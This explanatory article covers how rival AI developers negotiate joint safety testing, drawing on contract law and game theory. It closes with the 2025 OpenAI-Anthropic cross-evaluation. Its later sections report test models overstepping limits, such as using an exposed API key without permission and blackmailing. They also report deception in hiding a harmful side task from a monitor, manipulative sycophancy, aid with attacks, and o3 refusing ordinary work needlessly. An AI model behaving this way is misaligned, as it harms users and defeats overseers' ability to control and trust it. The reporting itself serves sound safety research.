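# How AI developers explore joint safety testing and incident sharing before signing an agreement

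## What firms can do together before they sign anything

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models sometimes cooperate on safety before any contract requires it. They hold talks, warn each other about attacks, or run small trials in which one company examines another's model. Exploratory cooperation covers all such activity before firms commit to terms for ongoing cooperation.

Suppose that two developers each have safety tests that the other lacks. One has a large collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules, and the other has built simulated workplaces in which a model gets the chance to deceive its employer. If each ran its tests on the other's model, which is called cross-testing, both would probably learn of faults they had missed, but each would also be letting a competitor's engineers spend weeks looking for faults in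 its product. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published weaknesses they found. Early in 2026, their lawyers worked on a legally binding contract for mutual testing, as the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* (2026).

### From first conversation to binding contract

Firms can talk informally without committing to anything. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety issues (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI might be embarrassed if nothing followed, but a partner could hardly sue over such a statement. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and bind nobody. Talking still carries some legal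 risk, because competition law applies to conversations between rivals whether or not they have signed anything.

The first document firms sign is often a non-disclosure agreement. It is binding from the day they sign it, and it requires each firm to keep what it learns secret and use it only for the stated purpose. It does not require either firm to share any particular information or run any tests.

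A letter of intent goes further by recording what the parties have agreed so far and what they have left open. Lawyers also call such documents memoranda of understanding or term sheets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Enforcing Preliminary Agreements* (2019) describes them as ground rules for the rest of the negotiation, which may cover confidentiality, disclosure and exclusivity (a promise not to negotiate with anyone else in the meantime). Hwang (2019), a law professor, argues that they function less as contracts than as signs that a deal is progressing. On that view, two AI developers would use a letter of intent mainly to show their own engineers and lawyers that the project deserves their time.

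A pilot is a small trial that commits each firm to a specified piece of work for a limited period. For example, the firms might agree to provide a few staff each and to allow two weeks of API access, which means using a model through the developer's programming interface without access to its internal systems.

Firms can draft a contract to set out how a continuing arrangement would work. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (2026) first reported the contract that the two companies discussed, and Rai (2026) summarised its terms in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models, and neither would retain the other's data from the tests. Drafting costs legal fees and records what each side might accept, but ordinarily neither side has to carry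 out the terms until both sign. A binding agreement then obliges each firm to provide the access or run the tests, and lets its partner claim damages if it does not.

Firms do not always take these steps in this order. OpenAI and Anthropic held their trial first and brought in lawyers for the larger contract afterwards. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, signed a voluntary agreement to share information, and then piloted the sharing among six companies.

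### Four kinds of cooperation

Firms also need to know which activity they are discussing, because each gives different information to different people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, separates three activities that people often treat as one. The last three rows of the table come from the brief. The table also includes joint testing, which the brief does not treat as a separate category.

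| Activity | Timing | Direction | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | During an agreed period, without waiting for an incident | Both ways, if each firm tests the other | The developer of the tested model, and the public if the firms publish |
| Information sharing | Continuing | Several directions | Other developers, researchers, governments |
| Incident reporting | After an event, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority | Regulators and oversight bodies |
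| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | The developer's own teams, affected parties, outside specialists |

The distinction between information sharing and incident reporting matters most in practice. Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust, while reporting is usually a legal duty that applies only when an event crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes, for example, that California officials said the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better for near misses and other minor events. It also warns that companies would hold back information if taking part in a sharing scheme triggered a duty to report. Its own scheme is voluntary,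 and its 2026 slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, state that the scheme has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The phrase "risk sharing" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In AI safety it often means that firms exchange knowledge about risks, as when one developer tells another about a new jailbreak. In contract law and economics it means that the parties divide the cost if something goes wrong. Firms can exchange knowledge about risks while each still pays in full for its own accidents. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) describes a contract that did divide the cost. When Apple sold a factory to the computer manufacturer SCI in 1996, it promised to buy a percentage of its computers and circuit boards from SCI for three years, rather than a fixed number. SCI therefore bore much of the loss if demand for Apple's computers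 fell. Neither the terms that Rai reports for the cross-testing contract nor the Forum's description of its agreement includes anything comparable.

### What each firm stands to gain and lose

The most direct benefit of cross-testing is finding flaws before they do harm. A company's own testers tend to share assumptions with the colleagues who built the model, and Rai says the proposed contract aims to find risks that conventional testing could miss.

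Sharing incidents may also warn firms about problems before they encounter them. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of unexpected behaviour by its own models. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key and used it without permission. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for publishing, which was that other developers might meet the same problems as their systems reach similar capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements, but it is assessing its own programme and does not name any of the improvements in its brief.

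A clean safety test by a competitor should also persuade outsiders more than a company's report on itself, because a competitor has little reason to flatter. It would persuade them less if the two firms had agreed beforehand that each could veto what the other published.

Among the drawbacks of working together, staff time is the easiest to measure, and firms can estimate it fairly well from a pilot. The loss of trade secrets is harder to estimate. Gilson and colleagues cite a case in which the drug company Eli Lilly collaborated with a smaller firm, Emisphere, and set up a secret research team that used information from the collaboration for outside purposes. A federal court held that Emisphere could end the contract. Among AI developers the closest equivalent is distillation, in which a firm trains its model on the outputs of another firm's model and so copies some of its abilities. Testers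 routinely collect large numbers of outputs. The reported ban on retaining data would address this danger, although neither company could easily check that the other had complied.

Results that become public can bring bad publicity, and if a firm's model does worse than its rival's, the rival's customers may read about it. Even unpublished results leave a written record of known faults. If one of those faults later causes harm, a plaintiff or regulator can ask why the firm had not fixed it months after learning of it. The Forum's brief acknowledges that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

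Even when each firm opens one model to the other, these risks may be quite unequal. The firm with the stronger model has more to lose from distillation, while the firm with the better tests reveals more of its methods.

### When "non-binding" is not quite true

American courts rarely make a company pay for leaving a negotiation. *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores and the Myth of Precontractual Reliance* (Scott, 2007) reports a study by Scott and Alan Schwartz of 105 disputes litigated between 1999 and 2003. In thirty of them, one side spent money in the hope of a deal before the parties had agreed on anything. The courts denied liability in 87% of these.

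The outcomes were less predictable in the other 75 cases, where the parties had settled at least some important terms. In 27, the courts refused recovery because the parties had indicated they did not yet intend to be bound. In 36, the courts held that the parties could already have made a complete contract, even though they had planned a more formal document. In the remaining 12, the courts found a binding duty to keep negotiating in good faith. All of these disputes were serious enough for somebody to sue, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often preliminary agreements bind firms in ordinary business.

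The duty to negotiate comes from a framework that federal judge Pierre Leval set out in 1987. Under a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything and only the formal paperwork is missing, so either can demand performance. Under a Type II agreement, they have settled some major terms and left others open. Neither can demand the final deal, but each must make an honest attempt to reach it, and both may walk away if the attempt fails. Scott writes that courts in at least thirteen states had adopted the framework by 2007.

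A letter of intent between two AI developers could therefore describe its testing terms as non-binding and still create an enforceable duty, if it also contained a promise to negotiate in good faith. The price of breaking that promise depends on the state:

- New York courts usually limit damages to out-of-pocket costs, according to the law firm McCarter & English (2023).
- A California appeals court took a similar position in a case against Baskin Robbins, which FindLaw's *California Court Morphs Unenforceable "Agreement to Agree"* describes. It excluded lost profits because nobody could know what the final terms would have been, or whether there would have been any.
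- Delaware's highest court went further in *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013). As projectfinance.law's *Agreements to Negotiate in Good Faith May Mean More Than You Think* explains, the party that breaks such a promise may in some circumstances owe what the other would have gained from the finished deal.

For cross-testing, the out-of-pocket measure would mostly cover salaries and computing costs. The Delaware measure would be awkward to apply because a safety test has no sale price and earns no obvious profit. A firm that wants to avoid the question can leave out the promise to negotiate and state that neither side has any obligation until both sign the final contract.

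Schwartz and Scott (2007) use a model to explain why firms sign unfinished agreements. In the model, a joint project could take several forms, and the parties must spend money to find out which of them, if any, is worth pursuing. A preliminary agreement divides the early work between the parties and sets when each must do its part, but commits them to continue only if the project proves worthwhile.

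In this model the typical breach is delay. Suppose that each developer must spend $1 million preparing its tests, and that there is an even chance that the first results will show the exercise to be pointless. A firm that waits for its partner's results avoids the expense half the time, an expected saving of $500,000. If the results are good, it bargains with a partner that has already spent its money. A firm that expects its partner to wait may refuse to begin. Schwartz and Scott conclude that when one party delays strategically, courts should award verifiable costs to the party that kept to the schedule.

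### Contracts that let partners learn about each other

Gilson and colleagues study how contracts are designed to deal with the same uncertainty. They examined twelve contracts for joint product development and describe three in detail. Each combines enforceable rules about meetings, information and disputes with expectations about future business that no court would enforce. Gilson and colleagues call this braiding.

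Under a five-year agreement, the farm-machinery maker Deere brought the engine-parts maker Stanadyne into a programme in which Deere's teams graded suppliers twice a year on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", a measure of how well the supplier's people worked with Deere's. The agreement did not oblige Deere to buy anything, or Stanadyne to supply anything, beyond orders actually placed.

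The agreement between the drug company Warner-Lambert and the smaller firm Ligand comes closer to a pilot. It began with a fifteen-month exploratory phase, after which the project would end unless Warner-Lambert gave written notice that it wanted to continue. A committee with three members from each company directed the research and had to decide unanimously. Disagreements went to two senior executives, who would learn by handling them whether the other company was reasonable to deal with.

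Such arrangements can restrain cheating with little help from a court. Each firm spends time learning what the other can do and how it behaves in a dispute, and would have to start again with a new partner. The more the two have learned, the more each loses by driving the other away. A later article, *Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2010), criticises earlier research for assuming that informal enforcement depends on existing trust. A formal process can help produce that trust.

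How far this applies to AI developers is uncertain. Gilson and colleagues say that their three contracts frame the theory but do not prove it. Each contract also joins parties that need something from each other, either a buyer and its supplier or a funder and its researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same customers, and either can release a model without the other's tests. Losing the partner would therefore hurt each of them less than it would have hurt Deere or Stanadyne. Each could also use what it learns about the other's abilities to compete against it, so rivals have reason to keep a first trial small and limit what the other can see.

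## What talk and small trials reveal about a partner

A firm that keeps its first trial small loses little if the partner cheats, but it may also learn little about how the partner would behave with more at stake. Conversations before the trial may also reveal little, because a dishonest partner can say the same things as an honest one. Game theorists have studied both problems for decades, usually in models with two players and a few numbers.

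### When a firm's word is worth something

Suppose two developers each know of attacks on AI models that the other has not seen. Each decides whether to share or withhold what it knows, without seeing the other's choice. The tables below show each developer's payoff, with Firm A's first in each cell. The numbers come from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), which uses them for a pair of hunters and a pair of business partners.

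In the sharing game, each firm prefers to share if the other does:

| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Firm A withholds | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A firm that shares alone exposes its weaknesses and receives nothing in return. Neither firm has a reason to change its decision if both share or if both withhold, since a firm that began sharing while the other withheld would see its payoff drop from 7 to 0. Economists call each of these stable outcomes a Nash equilibrium, and they call the game a stag hunt.

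In the taking game, each firm prefers to take without giving:

| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Firm A withholds | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns one point more by withholding, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get 6, although each would have got 7 if neither had withheld.

Firm A might announce beforehand that it will share. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a statement. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the statement passes both tests because the friend who named it gains nothing by going somewhere else. Much the same would apply to two developers choosing a common file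 format for their warnings.

In the taking game, "we will share" fails both tests. If Firm B believes it and shares, Firm A gets 8 by breaking its word and 7 by keeping it. Firm A also wants Firm B to share whether or not Firm A plans to. Even if Firm B believed the promise, it would do better by withholding.

In the sharing game, the same announcement is self-committing. If Firm A thinks that Firm B believes it, Firm A expects Firm B to share, and then prefers sharing (9) to withholding (8). Talk could therefore help, because two firms may both withhold only because each expects the other to. But it would have to change their expectations a good deal. If *p* is the chance that the partner shares, sharing is worth 9*p* and withholding is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so a firm should share only when *p* is above 7/8.

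The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that talk should fail even here. A firm that plans to withhold still does better if its partner shares (8) than if its partner withholds (7), so it would also announce that it will share, and its partner would learn nothing from the announcement. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". The announcement passes the self-committing test but fails the self-signalling test.

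Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument is strong but suspect that talk would still do a lot to help the players coordinate. Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if a firm decides what to do before it speaks, but less clearly so if it speaks first, because being believed then gives it a reason to do what it said.

Competition law offers some indirect support for taking talk seriously. Two companies that agree to restrict output face the same problem as the developers in the sharing game, since each wants the other to cut production whatever it intends to do itself. If companies' invitations to restrict output never worked, there would be little reason for antitrust law to discourage them. Farrell and Rabin think common sense and experiments mostly support suspicion of such talk.

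### Talking about facts and terms

Developers also make factual claims to each other, such as how serious an attack is or how well a safeguard works. These claims are credible if the speaker wants the listener to have an accurate picture. Farrell and Rabin use the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job regardless, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

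Most exchanges between rivals probably fall in between. A developer that has found a new jailbreak may want its competitor to fix the flaw, because a public disaster would hurt the whole industry. It may also want to overstate the danger a little, so that the competitor's engineers drop other work. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can still learn something in such a case, provided the statements are vague. If the firms rate attacks only as minor, serious or critical, a developer that wants to exaggerate slightly may choose the correct category because the next one up would exaggerate too much. If it wants to exaggerate more, even three categories may be too many for its ratings to be believable.

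Some information stays hidden because neither firm wants to speak first. A firm that asks its rival directly whether it has seen a particular attack reveals that it knows about the attack. Farrell and Rabin point out that a mediator can help by asking each side separately and passing on only what both would want the other to know.

Developers may also disagree about whose terms to adopt. Two developers might both prefer common safety tests to separate ones, while each wants its own tests to become the standard. If both announce that they will use their own, they still have no common standard. Rabin showed that enough rounds of talk should leave each side with at least what it would get under the other's favourite arrangement, because either can give up and let the other choose. But Farrell's earlier work suggests that the bargaining itself can use up much of what the two would gain by agreeing.

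### Why a firm might start small

When a developer cannot tell from talk whether a partner is trustworthy, it can run a small trial. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the partner is trustworthy. It would gain 4 from full cooperation with a trustworthy partner and lose 6 with an untrustworthy one. The expected value of full cooperation is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the developer refuses, even though half of the partners it turns away would have treated it well.

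A pilot at one-tenth of the scale divides all these payoffs by ten, so its expected payoff is −0.1. If only trustworthy partners reciprocate, the firm can move to full cooperation with a partner that does and stop with one that doesn't, which adds an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2. Starting with a pilot therefore gives an expected payoff of 1.9 on a project the firm would otherwise have refused.

An untrustworthy partner may behave well during the pilot to reach the larger stage. Let *m* be the share of untrustworthy partners that do this. The firm then continues with all of the trustworthy partners and these imitators, so the second step is worth 2 − 3*m*.

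| Share of untrustworthy partners that imitate (*m*) | Chance that a partner that reciprocated is trustworthy | Value of the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 1/3 | 75% | 1 |
| 2/3 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −1 |

The second step stops being worthwhile at *m* = 2/3, but the pilot's results would not show this. If imitators contribute as much during the pilot as trustworthy partners do, five in six pilots go well at that point, and the average pilot gains about 0.23 instead of losing 0.1. Managers who judged the partnership by these results would want to expand it even though expansion was no longer worthwhile.

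The less untrustworthy partners give up by waiting, the more of them will behave well during the pilot so that they can exploit the firm later. A partner that takes what it can during the pilot gets a tenth of what it could take at full scale. Ignoring delay and the small burden of behaving well, it does better to wait if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that the firm will go on to full scale. A pilot at one-hundredth of full scale would be safer for the firm, but the partner would then do better to wait if it saw more than a one-in-a-hundred chance. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) similarly describes how low stakes make it less risky to cooperate, but also more attractive to cooperate now in order to exploit the other side later.

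### Raising the stakes slowly

A firm can reduce this danger by adding steps between the pilot and full cooperation. The economist Joel Watson developed this idea in articles published in 1999 and 2002, and *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) extends it to many kinds of partner. In the 2022 model, a principal chooses how large a project to entrust to an agent in each period. If the agent cooperates, both earn an amount proportional to the project's size and the relationship continues. If the agent betrays the principal, the agent makes a one-time gain, the principal takes a loss, and the relationship ends.

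Agents differ in how much they would gain from betraying the principal, and only the agent knows its own gain. Suppose that full cooperation pays the agent 1 each period and that the agent values next period's payoff at 90% of the same payoff today. Cooperating indefinitely is then worth 10. The agent can remain a reliable partner if it would gain less than 10 by betraying a full-sized project. If it would gain more, it will eventually betray the principal, who wants that to happen while the project is small.

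If the principal raises the stakes quickly, a bad agent waits for the larger prize. Raising them slowly gives a bad agent less reason to wait, but it also keeps a good pair on small projects for longer. Hua and Watson find that in equilibrium the project starts small and grows gradually to its maximum size. Some cooperation is possible as long as there is any chance of meeting a good partner.

In the model, the principal always notices betrayal, but an AI developer that secretly trained on a partner's outputs might never be caught. Raising the stakes slowly does not expose a partner whose cheating stays hidden. A partner's reliability in the model also depends on how much it values the future. If the agent in the example valued next period's payoff at only 50% of today's, indefinite cooperation would be worth 2 instead of 10, and many more agents would eventually cheat. A developer would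 be closer to that case if its managers expected a decisive lead within a year or expected to run out of money.

Pilots are more dependable for judging a partner's competence. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) analyses companies that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it could carry out a large project. A supplier that doesn't know how to make good parts cannot easily hide this during a trial order, though it can hide its intentions. A fortnight of cross-testing would similarly show each developer whether the other's engineers can run useful tests and report them clearly. It would reveal much less about what the other developer will do once it has access to a more valuable model.

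Andreoni and Samuelson tested the effect of starting small with 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 short games, always against a new partner, and each game had two rounds. In each round, a player could either take a sum of money or give the partner three times as much. A player always earned more by taking, whatever the partner did, but both earned more if both gave than if both took. The total at stake was the same in every game, but the computer varied how much of it was at stake in each round.

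A partner's cooperation in the first round was poor evidence of what they would do in the second. When the first round carried 10% of the stakes, 78% of players cooperated in it, but only 8% cooperated in the second. When the stakes were split evenly, 42% cooperated in the first round and 14% in the second. In games where both rounds carried some money, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times. In the second round of those games, both cooperated again in just 26 and both defected in 127.

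Pairs still earned more when they started small. A pair could earn between 20 and 60 points, and the average was 32.7 when 60% of the stakes were in the second round, but about 25 when all the stakes were in one round. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that pairs did best when the second round was one and a half to two times as large as the first, a much smaller increase than the tenfold one in the illustration above.

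The students knew that the second round was the last, which gave them a strong reason to cheat in it, but firms usually expect to deal with each other again. Hua and Watson cite an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) on partnerships with no fixed end. Players who knew little about each other built trust when they could start with low stakes and raise them gradually.

### What happens when people can talk

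Laboratory experiments have also tested Aumann's argument. Researchers usually pay students according to their choices in a game, let some of them send messages first, and compare the results. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues, 1992) used a version of the sharing game in which the safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did. The risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, players reached the better outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one of them could send a message, and 90% when both could.

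These players had little reason to mislead anybody, because someone who intended to play safe would get 800 whether or not the partner took the risk. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore changed the payoffs so that a player who chose the safe option got 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 otherwise. This gave players the motive to mislead that Aumann described.

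The change made a large difference. When both players announced that they would cooperate, only half of the choices that followed were cooperative, compared with 96% when Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with Cooper's payoffs. Overall, both players could send messages, and 81% of the messages announced the cooperative choice, but players made that choice only 42% of the time. Talk still helped, since players cooperated only 19% of the time without messages.

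Charness got a more favourable result with 252 students in Barcelona. He paired them anonymously in each of ten periods, and one member of each pair marked on a slip of paper which choice they intended to make. The payoffs resembled those in the sharing game, including the motive to mislead. In one variant, the sender had to record a choice before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether students kept their word simply because they had written it down.

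| Condition | Senders who announced cooperation | Senders who cooperated after announcing it | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing game, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Sharing game, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Sharing game, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The prisoner's dilemma figures fit the theory, since most senders promised to cooperate and then did not, and few receivers believed them. In the sharing game, Aumann's prediction clearly failed when the message came before the choice. When the choice came first, the results varied widely between groups of six students. Two groups cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten periods. On his most cautious statistical test, Charness could not distinguish the results in this condition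 from those without messages.

It is unclear why Charness's students trusted each other more than those of Clark and colleagues did. When Charness used Clark and colleagues' payoffs but let only one player send a message, 84% of pairs still reached the better outcome. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that a handwritten mark may be taken more seriously than a message on a screen, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. One reading for developers is that a statement of intent means more when the partner thinks the decision is still open, though an outsider can seldom tell whether a company's board has already decided.

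The players in these experiments could only tick a box, but in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let people write what they liked. One player decided whether to trust a partner, who could then either keep $14 or take a fairer action that left the partner with $10 and gave the first player a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who ended up with nothing could not tell whether the cause was selfishness or bad luck. Without messages, 44% of the partners took the fairer action. When partners could write a note beforehand, 67% did, and the share of first players willing to trust them rose from 56% to 74%.

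Cross-testing has a similar problem. If a partner's tests turn up nothing, the developer may not know whether its model is sound or the partner made little effort. Charness and Dufwenberg explain their result by guilt, arguing that people dislike disappointing expectations they have raised. Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, model how such feelings might arise. In their model, evolution tends to favour people who find it moderately unpleasant to break a promise, which improves joint projects but still leaves them short of the best possible outcome.

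Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis (2010), *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combines many experiments in which not cooperating benefits the individual but hurts the group. Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, so a typical participant who could talk was more cooperative than roughly five in six of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a considerably stronger effect than written messages.

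Balliet's result seems to contradict the simple theory, in which talk is useless in the taking game. A likely explanation, from Farrell and Rabin, is that many people do not treat a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes as a dilemma. They are happy to cooperate if the other person does, so they gain more from cooperating than the money alone, and for them the taking game is really a sharing game. They may learn from a conversation whether the other person feels the same way, but they learn much less from a tick on an anonymous slip of paper, as in the Barcelona experiment.

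### From students to companies

The students in these experiments played for small sums, earning about $10 on average in Barcelona and between $7 and $24 in Wisconsin. They knew the payoffs exactly and didn't have to justify their choices to anyone, whereas an executive deciding whether to open a model to a competitor can only roughly estimate the payoffs and has to explain the decision to lawyers and shareholders.

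Some of these differences probably make companies less cooperative. In Wisconsin, players cooperated more when less money was at stake, and the rate of cooperation was 34% over the whole experiment but only 26% in the last ten games. Experienced negotiators with a lot to lose might therefore cooperate less than the students did. Employees who make a promise on their company's behalf may also leave before it is kept. An engineer who would be ashamed to let down a counterpart at another firm may be replaced by someone who knows only what the contract says.

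However, the students were anonymous and changed partners constantly, so nobody could build a reputation. Charness notes that reputation often matters a great deal outside the laboratory and may make coordination easier. A developer that broke a public promise to a rival would face criticism from journalists, regulators and its own staff.

The percentages from these experiments, such as the 86% success rate in Barcelona, are not estimates of how often two developers would keep an informal agreement. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful, because the same kind of people faced different payoffs. They suggest that talk helps much more when both sides would want to keep the agreement, and that a very small first step attracts many people who will not cooperate in a larger one. It seems reasonable to expect companies to respond to these incentives too, perhaps more strongly than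 students, since companies employ people to work out what each option is worth.

### Applying the theory to AI developers

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to the industry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, even when they would all prefer that everyone invest more. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, meaning a firm is more confident that others will cooperate. The other four concern what a firm gains or loses depending on who cooperates.

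The sharing game gives a rough idea of how much each of these four might matter. With the original payoffs, a firm should share only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its partner will. The table changes one payoff at a time, using illustrative numbers.

| Factor | Change to the sharing game | How sure the firm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both firms get 11 instead of 9 if both share | 70% |
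| Low exposure | A firm that shares alone gets 4 instead of 0 | 75% |
| Low advantage | A firm that withholds while its partner shares gets 6 instead of 8 | 70% |
| Shared downside | Both firms get 3 instead of 7 if both withhold | 75% |

Two reported terms of the contract between OpenAI and Anthropic fit this list. Limiting API access to models already on sale keeps exposure low, because the partner sees little that a paying customer could not. The ban on keeping data reduces what a partner can gain by taking without giving. A serious accident that damaged every developer's reputation would also encourage cooperation, by increasing the shared downside.

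Such terms could matter even more in the taking game, where trust alone does not help. If an enforceable ban on using a partner's outputs cut the reward for taking without giving from 8 to 6, a firm whose partner shared would get 7 by sharing and 6 by withholding. The firm would then be in a sharing game and would need to be only 50% sure that its partner would share. Talks that were previously useless could then help, provided that each firm could check that the other was obeying the ban.

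Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also recommend that companies correct mistaken beliefs about how much their interests conflict, and that they work together on shared research problems. Both suggestions suit two developers who are in a sharing game but think they are in a taking game. Joint research, or a pilot such as the one OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, would give their staff a reason to meet. Each developer would still struggle to learn how much its rival could earn by cheating, since the rival knows the figure best and has good reason to understate it.

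## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other company already sold. Both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results. In its companion report, OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

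Most of the tests were for misalignment, meaning a model acting against the wishes of its developers or users. Researchers at both companies built artificial situations designed to make a model misbehave. The results show what a model might do in those situations, but neither company claimed to measure how often ordinary customers would see such behavior.

### The terms of the exchange

The testers used the companies' public APIs, but each company relaxed some of its model-external safeguards, which are filters and monitors placed around a model rather than behaviour trained into it. Otherwise, a filter might have blocked a request for help with a bomb, and the tester would not have learned how the model itself responds. The results therefore describe the models, and products built on them could behave differently. OpenAI, for instance, adds further instructions and filters to ChatGPT.

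Anthropic tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison, so both reports cover all six models. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports came out, and newer models have since replaced all six, so the mid-2025 scores are of little use for judging current products.

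Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because the team wanted to use its existing tools with few changes and o3-pro did not work with the type of API that those tools best supported. The team also had to drop any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning, since it could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

The companies showed each other their results before publishing, to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. Each then wrote its own report, and neither report describes a right to block or change what the other company published.

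### What Anthropic's auditor found

Anthropic's largest test used one AI model to investigate another. The investigating model, called the auditor, was a version of Claude Opus 4 that would help with any request, including harmful ones. Researchers gave it a short description of a situation to explore, known as a seed prompt. The auditor invented the details, wrote the user's messages and made up the contents of any files the tested model opened. The standard Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversation, in nearly all cases without being told which model had been tested.

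In a test based on one seed prompt, the auditor posed as a partner at a wealth management firm whose AI adviser would soon receive orders to favour high-risk investments. GPT-4.1 followed those orders for a fictional 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatility. It proposed putting 55% of her money into shares and other volatile assets and 30% into alternatives such as hedge funds. It calculated that the firm's annual fees would rise from about 1% to around 3%, then drafted a sales pitch to reassure her.

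The team used 250 seed prompts and based the scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of situations. Clear gaps between models generally matched differences the researchers saw when they read the conversations.

o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the measures, even though the auditor and judge were both Claude models and might have favoured Claude. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when a simulated user wanted help to do harm. If their instructions encouraged cooperation, they often helped the user shop for nuclear materials or plan an attack on a sporting event, usually after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same things but tended to need a more elaborate excuse. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious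 as o3.

Anthropic's report is less clear about o4-mini. Its summary rates o4-mini, like o3, as at least as well aligned overall as the Claude models, but its detailed results group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures.

Caution sometimes led o3 to refuse requests needlessly. In these extreme scenarios, it scored high for needless refusals in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one conversation, o3 was supposed to be a cybersecurity assistant but would not even review a requirements document.

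All six models showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or praise for the user. The worst cases involved simulated users with apparent delusions. Models typically suggested getting help at first, then became encouraging after the user ignored the advice for a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Bowman and colleagues treat o3 as the exception to their general concern about sycophancy, though it also went along with a simulated cancer patient who first claimed that their oncologist was poisoning them and later described a conspiracy involving organised crime.

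Some of Anthropic's other tests gave a different ranking:

- In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the second. The Claude models managed this considerably more often, which made them the greater risk in absolute terms. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns and so may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini.
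- In a set of fictional dilemmas, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. The team had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other four.
- A second auditor, based on Sonnet 4, chose its own lines of attack and investigated each model 50 times. Here o3 resisted misuse no better than the Claude 4 models.

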